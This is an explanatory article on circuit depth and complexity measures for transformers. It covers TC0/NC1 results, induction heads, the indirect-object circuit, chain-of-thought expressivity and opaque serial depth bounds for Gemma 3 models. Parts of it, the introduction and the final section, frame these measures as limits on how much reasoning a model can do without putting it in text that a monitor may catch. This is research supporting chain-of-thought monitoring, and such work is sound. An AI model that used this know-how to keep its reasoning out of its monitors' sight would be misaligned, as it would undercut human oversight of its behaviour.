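# Circuit depth and complexity measures for transformer computation

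## What circuit, depth and size mean

Circuit depth and circuit size measure how much computation something does. Depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another, and size is the number of parts involved. Researchers have tried several ways to quantify both for the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Much of their interest comes from models that reason. These models do some of their reasoning in text that people can read, and may do some inside the network, where people can't read it.

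The word "circuit" has two meanings in this work. Complexity theorists, who study how hard functions are to compute, use it for an idealised network of logic gates. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use it for a part of a trained network that accounts for some behaviour. Both kinds of circuit have a depth and a size, but a depth of 4 in one sense implies very little about depth in the other.

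### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard formal picture, in which the network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position. The last layer's vector at the final position determines the prediction of the next token. One run from input tokens to prediction is called a forward pass. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so an easy sentence goes through as many layers as a hard one.

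A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and are the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value vector from the same position as the key. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. A head "attends" to a token when this weight is large. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

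Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

$$x_{\text{after attention}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{after MLP}} = x_{\text{after attention}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{after attention}})$$

The vector at each position is thus a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between layers. Layer 9 can read what layer 2 wrote even if the layers in between did nothing with it, and layer 2's contribution can also go straight to the output. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, but a given chain may be shorter.

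To produce more than one token, the model appends each predicted token to its input and runs again. Chain of thought is text that a model generates this way before its answer. It lets a computation continue over many forward passes, but only the predicted token passes from the final layer back to the first.

### Depth and size in a Boolean circuit

A Boolean circuit is a directed graph of simple gates, without loops, that computes a function from input bits to an output bit. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe a circuit by its size, depth, fan-in and basis. The size is the number of gates, and the depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The fan-in is the largest number of inputs to any gate, and the basis is the set of allowed gate types, such as AND, OR and NOT.

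Parity shows how size and depth interact. The parity of 8 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, since it outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. For 8 bits, XOR gates can be arranged in a chain, where the first gate combines bits 1 and 2, the second combines that result with bit 3, and so on up to bit 8. The chain uses 7 gates, and bit 1 passes through all of them, so the depth is 7.

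One can also pair the bits off. Four gates take the 8 bits two at a time, two more gates combine the four results, and a last gate combines the remaining two. That is again 7 gates, but now no bit passes through more than 3. (Kolaitis and Sengupta count the inputs as gates too, which would make the size 15. The depth is the same.)

AND and OR gates with unlimited fan-in can also compute the parity of 8 bits without XOR. Of the 256 possible inputs, 128 contain an odd number of ones. The circuit has one AND gate for each of these 128 patterns, which outputs 1 only on that pattern, so the gate for 10000000 outputs 1 only when bit 1 is on and bits 2 to 8 are off. One OR gate takes all 128 outputs as its inputs. Not counting negations, this circuit has depth 2 and 129 gates.

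The price of that shallowness grows fast. An OR of AND terms for the parity of n bits needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, so 64 bits would take about 9 × 10¹⁸. Permitting a few more levels doesn't rescue the approach: Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that AND, OR and NOT circuits of any fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates for parity as n grows. A different basis does rescue it. With threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, 9 gates are enough for 8 bits at depth 2. Eight of them test whether the input has at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to at least 8 ones, and the ninth works out from those answers whether the count is odd. (Majority gates, which are closely related, define TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that theorists most often compare with transformers.)

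The depth of a *function* is the smallest depth that any permitted circuit for it achieves, so it depends on which gates and what size are permitted. For 8-bit parity, the depth is 3 with two-input gates, 2 with unlimited AND and OR gates, and 1 if an 8-input XOR gate is permitted. The figure of 7 is the depth of one wasteful circuit for parity.

The depth of a transformer also depends on what counts as one step. Some authors call the number of layers the depth, which treats a whole layer as one step, although a single head in that layer may sum over thousands of positions. Counting additions and multiplications gives a much larger number for the same network, and both counts are valid.

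### Circuits inside trained networks

The interpretability sense of "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The paper defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network that consists of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and often a single neuron. One example is a family of neurons that respond to curves about 60 pixels in radius, each at its own orientation. The weights that connect an earlier, cruder curve detector to one of these neurons form a 5 × 5 grid, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so one can more or less read the algorithm from the weights.

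Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative. They also found that one neuron in the same network responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They pointed out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, that single connection in the graph amounts to 25 connections between meanings. The size of the circuit then depends on whether one counts neurons or meanings.

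Elhage and colleagues carried the approach over to transformers, starting with toy versions that had at most two layers and no MLPs. If one holds the attention weights at the values they took on some text, each attention layer becomes a linear map, and a two-layer network multiplies out into a sum. Writing E for the step that turns tokens into vectors, U for the step that turns the final vector into predictions, and H₁ and H₂ for the two attention layers:

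$$U(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1)E = UE + UH_1E + UH_2E + UH_2H_1E$$

Each term is a path from input to output. The first path skips attention and can only capture which token tends to follow which. The middle two go through one attention layer each, and the last goes through both. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In an attention-only network with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can pass through any one of the 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths.

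Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a model matter. They replace a component's output with something uninformative (zero, an average, or its value on another input) and see how the model's predictions change. Elhage and colleagues ablated paths by length. They froze the attention weights, ran the model repeatedly while raising the maximum path length, and recorded how much the predictions improved each time. In their two-layer model, the paths through two heads made little difference.

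This network is more than one step deep, though it can appear to be only one step deep when the attention weights are frozen. Freezing them also freezes any influence the first layer has on where the second layer attends, and in this model that influence was the important one.

### The induction head, a path through two layers

Elhage and colleagues gave the name induction head to an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text so far contains the token A followed by B, and A has just come up again, the head raises the probability of B. It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

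1. At the position of B, the earlier head attends to the token just before it and writes information about A into B's residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from A. The key at B now carries A as well, so the two match. The head attends to B and copies it into the prediction.

The first head feeds the keys of the second, so the path has two steps. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. A follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued that such pairs also play a major part in how larger models pick up patterns from their input.

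*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an intuitive reason to think the induction heads task needs two layers. At the start, the positions of B and of the second A share no information, and one layer has to bring some across before another can use it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer would have to be. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single layer fails if its size stays fixed or grows more slowly than the sequence length. As with parity, using one level fewer requires vastly more parts, so the task needs two layers only if the network is to stay a reasonable size.

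Ablation gives evidence that trained models rely on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they had to learn from the prompt alone. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could do some of the task. Because enough damage will hurt any network, the researchers also zeroed an equal number of other heads, picked at random, and this had little effect.

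### The indirect-object circuit and its three tests

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) moved from toy models to a small but real language model, applying the method to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its signal along chosen paths with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for a large drop in the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John". They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

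The longest path through this circuit passes through four heads in a row, in a network of 12 layers. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the token after it. At the second "John", an induction head uses that information to signal that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. (Duplicate-token heads supply much the same signal by a shorter path.) S-inhibition heads move the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that the name-mover heads give to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output.

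The depth and size of this circuit both depend on what is counted. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The depth of four leaves out whatever those MLPs contribute between the heads. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

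Ablating heads by setting their outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a head's average output. They used mean ablation instead, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps what is constant across those sentences, such as the grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

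To judge the result, they measured the average gap between the model's scores for the two names, F, which is 3.56 for the full model M. With F(C) for the same gap when only the circuit C is left intact, they proposed three tests:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It came to 0.46, which means that the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.
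- **Completeness:** the circuit should contain everything the model uses. For any set K of the circuit's nodes, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should have similar effects, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. For every node v there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes the score noticeably. Every node passed, though for some of them the change was only about 1% of the original score.

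If a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side and either is enough for the right answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the other. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a search for the worst possible K still found sets where the circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original gap, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test.

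A sceptic would probably press the comparison with a simpler baseline circuit that Wang and colleagues built, which has no backup heads and is about half the size.

Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's, but random knockouts revealed its incompleteness far more easily. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't determine how large the circuit for a behaviour is.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark and reports about 80% accuracy for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they used an easier test, which checks whether the model scores Mary above John.

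### How definitions vary now

Most current definitions still treat a circuit as a subgraph but differ on what it contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows nodes to be either components, such as attention layers and MLPs, or features, with edges representing the flow of information between them. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also requires the subgraph to be sufficient to produce a given behaviour. Sufficiency is close to faithfulness, and a circuit can be sufficient even if it omits a redundant mechanism.

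The term "feature" is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features, including single neurons, directions in activation space, and the elements of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary.) *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that such a dictionary is only one way to break up the activations. Two researchers using different dictionaries can get graphs with different numbers of nodes from the same model on the same input.

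Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, replaces the usual "hard" circuit with a "soft" one that has no sharp boundary. A hard circuit is the smallest subgraph that keeps performance within some margin of the full model's, and Sun notes that it can change considerably with the margin and the measure of performance. A soft circuit gives every edge a number, the change in performance from ablating that edge. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, that means over 79,000 numbers. A soft circuit has no size in the ordinary sense until someone picks a cutoff.

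### Capacity, use and description

A depth or size can describe three different things, and the induction head is a convenient case for telling them apart.

Depth can describe a function or an architecture. A two-layer attention-only transformer can apply at most two attention heads in sequence, whatever its weights or input text. This limit describes the network's *capacity*, meaning what it could compute in one pass. Opaque serial depth, an upper bound calculated from the architecture, also describes capacity.

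A complexity measure can describe a network's run on one input, which is called *use*. Elhage and colleagues found that when the current token has not occurred before, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. A network with fixed weights can therefore take the two-step path on one sentence and not on another.

The term "circuit" can also describe the graph that a method extracts from a network. Such a graph is a *description*, and it depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network. For example, the induction mechanism has two nodes if we treat each head as a node, but more if, like Sun, we split each head into query, key, value and output. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of learned features for a single prompt, are also descriptions.

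People measure depth and size mainly to learn how much reasoning can happen, or does happen, inside one forward pass. If a model has to write down its intermediate steps, someone who reads its chain of thought may be able to follow them, but steps that fit inside a single pass need never appear in the text. A model may use fewer steps on a given problem than its capacity allows, and researchers often have only an extracted circuit as evidence of how many it used.

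*A Implies B* (2024) tests Gemma and Mistral models on small logic puzzles. For example, a model is told that A or B implies C, D implies E, A is true, B is false, and D is true, and is asked for the truth value of C. The first token of its answer has to name the right fact, so the model must find the relevant rule and fact before it writes anything. In Gemma-2-9B, the paper identifies four groups of attention heads that act in sequence. Typical heads from each group locate the rule (layer 19), move the rule's information onward (layer 23), process the facts (layer 26), and select the answer (layer 30).

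Gemma-2-9B may well solve the puzzle in four steps of unwritten reasoning, but the puzzle doesn't necessarily require four. The same researchers trained three-layer transformers on it from scratch. These have room for at most three attention heads in sequence, yet they reached nearly perfect accuracy with a mechanism that combines the stages.

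## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Three layers were enough for the logic puzzles, but for some other problems, any fixed number of layers may be too few once the input is long enough. Complexity theorists have studied which problems these are by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits.

### Three classes of circuits

A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so parity needs one circuit for 8 bits and another for 9. Theorists therefore study circuit families, which contain one circuit for each input length n, and ask how depth and size grow with n. The three classes of families that matter most for transformers all allow size to grow polynomially (like n² or n⁵, but not like 2ⁿ).

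| Class | Gates | Depth | Some problems it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT; unlimited fan-in | constant | adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority | constant | parity, counting, adding n numbers, multiplication, sorting |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT; fan-in of two | proportional to log n | everything in TC0, evaluating Boolean formulas |

AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because it contains neither parity nor majority. Whether TC0 is smaller than NC1 is an open question. Most theorists expect that it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

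### Why a forward pass fits in TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, and that each value in the network uses a number of bits proportional to log n. With that many bits, a vector can identify any position in the input but can't store the whole input.

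The proof reuses the trick that computed parity at depth 2, with one AND gate for each relevant input pattern. That is ruinously expensive for n bits, but c·log₂ n bits have only nᶜ patterns, so *any* function of so few bits has a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 (Merrill and Sabharwal count the negations as a level). A layer then takes five stages:

1. Compare the vectors at every pair of positions, all in parallel (depth 3).
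2. For each position, add up its n comparison scores, so that they can serve as weights.
3. Scale each vector by its weight (depth 3).
4. Add up the n scaled vectors.
5. Combine the results of all the heads and apply the MLP (depth 3).

Stages 2 and 4 add n numbers, which threshold gates can do at some constant depth; call it s. A layer therefore costs 9 + 2s. Turning the tokens into vectors costs another 3, so a transformer with L layers has a circuit of depth

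$$3 + (9 + 2s)L$$

Nothing in this expression depends on n. A longer input makes the circuit wider and leaves its depth alone.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a stricter version, in which one simple program generates the circuits for all lengths. Without that condition, a circuit family can solve even undecidable problems, because each circuit can have the right answers built in. The stricter version lets them compare transformers with ordinary algorithms. For example, if TC0 doesn't contain every polynomial-time problem, no fixed-depth transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size.

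The complexity class depends on the assumed precision. If the number of bits stays constant, an attention head can't represent an average over all positions once the input is long enough. Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that such transformers can compute only functions in AC0. Real models use a constant number of bits, often 16, so on a literal reading they can't compute parity for every input length. Theorists still mostly assume logarithmic precision, partly because nearly all transformer designs look alike at constant precision.

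### Composing 1,024 permutations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, such as swapping the first and the third. Applying 1,024 of these permutations in order has the same effect as a single permutation. One way to find it is to combine the first with the second, then the result with the third, and so on. This takes 1,023 steps, and each step after the first uses the previous result.

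Composition is associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc), so combining neighbouring pairs reduces 1,024 permutations to 512, then 256, and finally one after 10 rounds. The total work is still 1,023 compositions. A million permutations would take 20 rounds, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the length, and the problem is in NC1.

The same chain and the same tree work for parity, but a shallower circuit can also compute it by counting all the ones at once. Counting is not enough to compose permutations, because their order matters. Barrington proved in the 1980s that if TC0 contained the problem of composing permutations of five objects, it would contain all of NC1.

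Barrington's proof uses permutations to simulate logic gates. Each gate combines two permutations a and b by doing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. If either is replaced with "do nothing", the remaining steps cancel. The result can therefore differ from "do nothing" only when both a and b are present, as with an AND gate. With five objects, one can choose a and b so that the result can serve as the input to another such gate, however deeply the gates are nested. With four objects or fewer, gates nested deeply enough always produce "do nothing". Mathematicians call groups with this property solvable.

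Therefore, unless TC0 equals NC1, every transformer with a fixed number of layers fails to compose permutations of five objects at some sequence length, but the theorem doesn't specify that length.

### Shortcuts through sequential problems

A problem can look sequential without needing much depth. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a finite number of states. A two-state automaton can compute parity, for example. The obvious way to run an automaton on T symbols takes T steps, which a transformer could reproduce with one layer per symbol. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

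"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with log T, where T is the input length. Each input symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, and the network composes these functions in a tree instead of tracking the state symbol by symbol.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem splits an automaton into simple parts. For solvable automata, these parts are counters and memory cells, and one transformer layer can simulate each of them. The resulting depth depends on the number of states and not on T, although the width can become enormous. Two layers are enough to track the position of someone walking left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor is and however many moves they make. For non-solvable automata, such as the one that composes permutations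 of five objects, no constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width exists unless TC0 equals NC1.

Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a wide range of automata, and the models learned shortcuts through ordinary training. These shortcuts were brittle and did poorly on sequence lengths not seen in training. Still, the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to the depth a transformer needs. For example, a transformer can track 500 moves along a corridor in two layers, while a person would follow them one by one.

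### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can run any automaton on n symbols if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n. Liu and colleagues' similar result needed a simplified architecture and different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal used one set of weights for all lengths and a block of layers that the network repeats more often on longer inputs. If the layers may differ, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 of them are enough (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), which is 45 layers for the list of 1,024 permutations.

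A transformer with log depth can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. In the first round the transformer finds which pairs of points are at most two steps apart, in the second at most four, then eight, and so on. This takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. The construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

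Solving the automaton formula for list length shows what a fixed depth guarantees. With 32 layers, a transformer can handle lists of up to 64 permutations. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which would take 33 layers by the same formula.) The formula guarantees that suitable weights exist, and a cleverer construction might handle longer lists with the same number of layers.

Trained models did much better than the guarantee at small depths. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to compose even permutations of five objects, of which there are 60, and recorded the longest list on which each depth reached 95% accuracy. The best models fitted the line

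$$\text{layers} = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

The slope is close to the theoretical value of 4, but the intercept is very different. For a 12-layer model, the line gives about 55 permutations, while the construction guarantees only 2.

Increasing width helped far less than increasing depth. With six layers, widening the vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers raised the fitted length from about 9 to about 30. Going from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512 raised it from about 23 to about 310. The width result is based on only four widths, but it agrees with the theory, since a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially.

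A network that repeats its layers can also match its depth to the problem. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 280 parameters that evaluates the innermost brackets of a Boolean expression on each pass, so an expression nested d levels deep takes d passes. Evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit probably needs more than logarithmic depth, because otherwise every polynomial-time problem would be highly parallelisable.

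### How chain of thought adds serial steps

The TC0 theorem covers a single forward pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it no longer applies if the model reads its own output. A model composing permutations with a chain of thought can write down the running result after each one, so each pass only has to combine two permutations.

Li and colleagues proved that T tokens of chain of thought let a transformer of constant depth solve any problem that Boolean circuits of size T can solve. Roughly, the model can write the value of one gate per token. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, so a chain of 1,000 tokens can evaluate 1,000 gates even when each gate depends on the one before.

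In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a chain of logarithmic length adds little and that one of linear length adds more. Later results showed that transformers with logarithmic chains stay within TC0, because a chain of log n tokens can take only polynomially many forms and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, given logarithmic precision and a slightly idealised form of attention.

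Adding log n layers is enough to compose n permutations, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, adding log n tokens of chain of thought is not. Each layer passes on a whole vector at every position, while each new token carries only a few bits.

### The ceiling of a task

Most of these theorems concern whether some transformer exists that can solve a problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how well an already trained transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach. The depth and size must be fixed first, because at any single input length a large enough lookup table is always right.

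For random lists of even permutations, the ceiling on accuracy falls towards 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, as the lists get longer. This assumes a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If the lists may also contain odd permutations, guessing gives 1/120 but the ceiling is still 1/60, because a shallow circuit can count the odd permutations and rule out half of the answers. If nearly every list has at most three permutations that move anything, the ceiling is close to 1, because a shallow circuit can pick those out and combine them.

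He and colleagues prove three theorems, all from the observation that a constant number of forward passes is itself a shallow circuit.

The first, called Necessity, applies when the chain is replaced with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling, because only the replacement and one final pass affect the answer.

The Depth theorem limits how well a shallow circuit can imitate the model's chains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the circuit's distribution of chains and the model's is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always composes long lists of even permutations correctly, that distance is at least about 59/60.

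The third, locality, applies once the chain is complete. The model then needs only one more pass to answer, so a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain as accurately as the model does.

He and colleagues extend the first two theorems to models that feed back vectors instead of tokens. The theorems therefore imply that the serial work has to pass through whatever the model feeds back, but not that a person can understand it.

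Their experiments are harder to interpret. They trained four-layer transformers to compose even permutations with a chain of thought, and these models were always right on lists of 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019 at every length, in line with their predicted chance rate of 1/60. However, four-layer models trained *without* a chain could correctly compose up to about 30 permutations. Four layers are therefore enough for a list of 8, so at that length the fall to chance reflects the models' learned reliance on the chain rather than a limit on what one pass can compute.

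In another of their experiments, models trained to write down only every k-th running result did no better than chance for every k above 1 that the researchers tried. Lack of depth is also an unlikely explanation here when k is small, since each pass would only have to combine a few permutations.

They also posed the permutation task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought no model scored above 0.03, even on lists of 4. The models did equally badly on adding numbers modulo 60, a task with a ceiling of 1, so their failure isn't evidence that the permutation task is serial. (He and colleagues also erased chains on mathematics benchmarks, where accuracy fell sharply but nobody knows the ceiling.)

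### Applying the theorems to one network

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. He and colleagues included a solvable group of 60 elements in their tests. Because the group is solvable, a shallow circuit can compose its elements perfectly. Yet their four-layer models without chain of thought got only a quarter of the long lists right, the same score as working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest.

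A trained network can also do less than its architecture allows. Eight-layer models trained by He and colleagues composed about 110 even permutations in one pass, while the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own models predicts about 31 for eight layers. The two groups used different training and slightly different measures of success, but eight layers can evidently compose more than 31.

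Membership of TC0 means very little for a single network with a limited context window. Such a network can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle a lookup table of depth 3 can reproduce everything it does. The theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a practical transformer may solve hard problems when n is small. The negative results are also mostly worst-case, so a transformer counts as failing if it gives one wrong answer at some length. The ceiling is an exception because it averages over inputs, but He and colleagues could work it out only for specially chosen tasks.

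For 32 layers, the formula 3 + (9 + 2s)L gives a depth of 291 + 64s, but this is not the depth of a practical circuit for a real model. The proof assumes that the whole vector at a position fits into c·log₂ n bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, and the pattern trick may need 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ AND gates to compute a single function of it. A circuit that did the arithmetic directly would be far smaller and have a different depth.

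The figure would also be the same for every prompt. For a 32-layer model, it would be 291 + 64s whether the task was composing 1,024 permutations or repeating the last word of a text.

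## Calculating opaque serial depth from an architecture

A meaningful depth for a particular model has to be calculated from the arithmetic the model does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) does this for Google's Gemma 3 models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps a model can complete without producing anything a person could read. If a task needs a longer chain, the model has to put some of its reasoning into text, where a monitor may catch it.

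Circuit depth depends on the function being computed, not on how engineers divide the code into layers. Counting layers would be simpler but ambiguous, because a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, could count as its own layer or as part of another.

### Gates and stopping points

The wires of these circuits carry numbers instead of single bits. Two kinds of gate count as one step each:

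- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum
- a function of one number that consists of analytic (roughly, very smooth) pieces. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone, has two such pieces.

All numbers have the same fixed precision. Each gate takes at most two inputs, so a sum of n numbers needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, adding them in pairs as in the tree for parity. A sum of 1,152 numbers takes 11 steps.

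Brown-Cohen and colleagues then define the depth of a network that computes a function f as

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{p}\ |p|$$

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f and have size polynomial in the network's number of weights, p ranges over paths through C, and |p| is the length of p. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables.

Finally, the calculation needs a list of interpretable nodes, the points in the circuit whose content a person can understand. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. A 500-token reply takes 500 forward passes, which can be treated as a single circuit. Each pass produces a token that the next pass takes as input, so a path between tokens covers at most one pass. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any interpretable node when that node is treated as a function of the interpretable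 nodes before it.

The user has to supply the list. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging a candidate node by testing whether people (or, in practice, other models) can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content alone. They also suggest looking at what training optimised the node to do. Training on human text gives tokens roughly their human meanings, but it doesn't do the same for the vectors inside the network.

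Nobody can search through all possible circuits, so the procedure gives an upper bound. It treats the network's own operations as a circuit and searches for the longest path between interpretable nodes, adding up the depth of each operation along it.

### A small network worked through

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output.

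1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
2. Each neuron in the second multiplies the four results by weights, all in parallel (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

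The true minimum for this network is 1. A ReLU network with a single input computes a piecewise linear function of one variable, and the second kind of gate can compute any such function, so one gate can replace the whole network. This replacement doesn't work when the output depends on two or more inputs, so it doesn't affect the figures for language models. But it shows that a correct upper bound can be far above the depth that the definition describes.

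### The bounds for Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and its vectors contain 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and in the other four it covers the whole context, which can be up to 32,768 tokens long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 169 steps for a layer of the first kind and 181 for one of the second. Looking up the token's vector, the final normalisation and scoring the possible next tokens add 48:

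$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490$$

They did the same for the larger models, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the calculations from the models' code and then checking the drafts. They also published a calculator that automatically computes a bound from a network's code.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
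| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The depth bounds scale mostly with the number of layers. The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest, but only 2.4 times the layers and 2.6 times the depth bound. Context length has very little effect. Doubling it adds 8 steps to the bound for the 1B model and 20 steps for the 27B model.

The calculator's bounds are about 28% too high because it counts operations separately, as they are written in the code, even when they could be combined. For a neuron that multiplies six numbers by weights, adds up the results and then adds a constant, the calculator counts 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 steps. But a three-level tree of additions can sum eight numbers, so it can include the constant, and 4 steps are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the excess acceptable because the calculator takes seconds, while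 a careful count by hand can take hours.

They also ran the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many MLPs ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. The model used 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token and had a calculated depth of 4,096. They compare this with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

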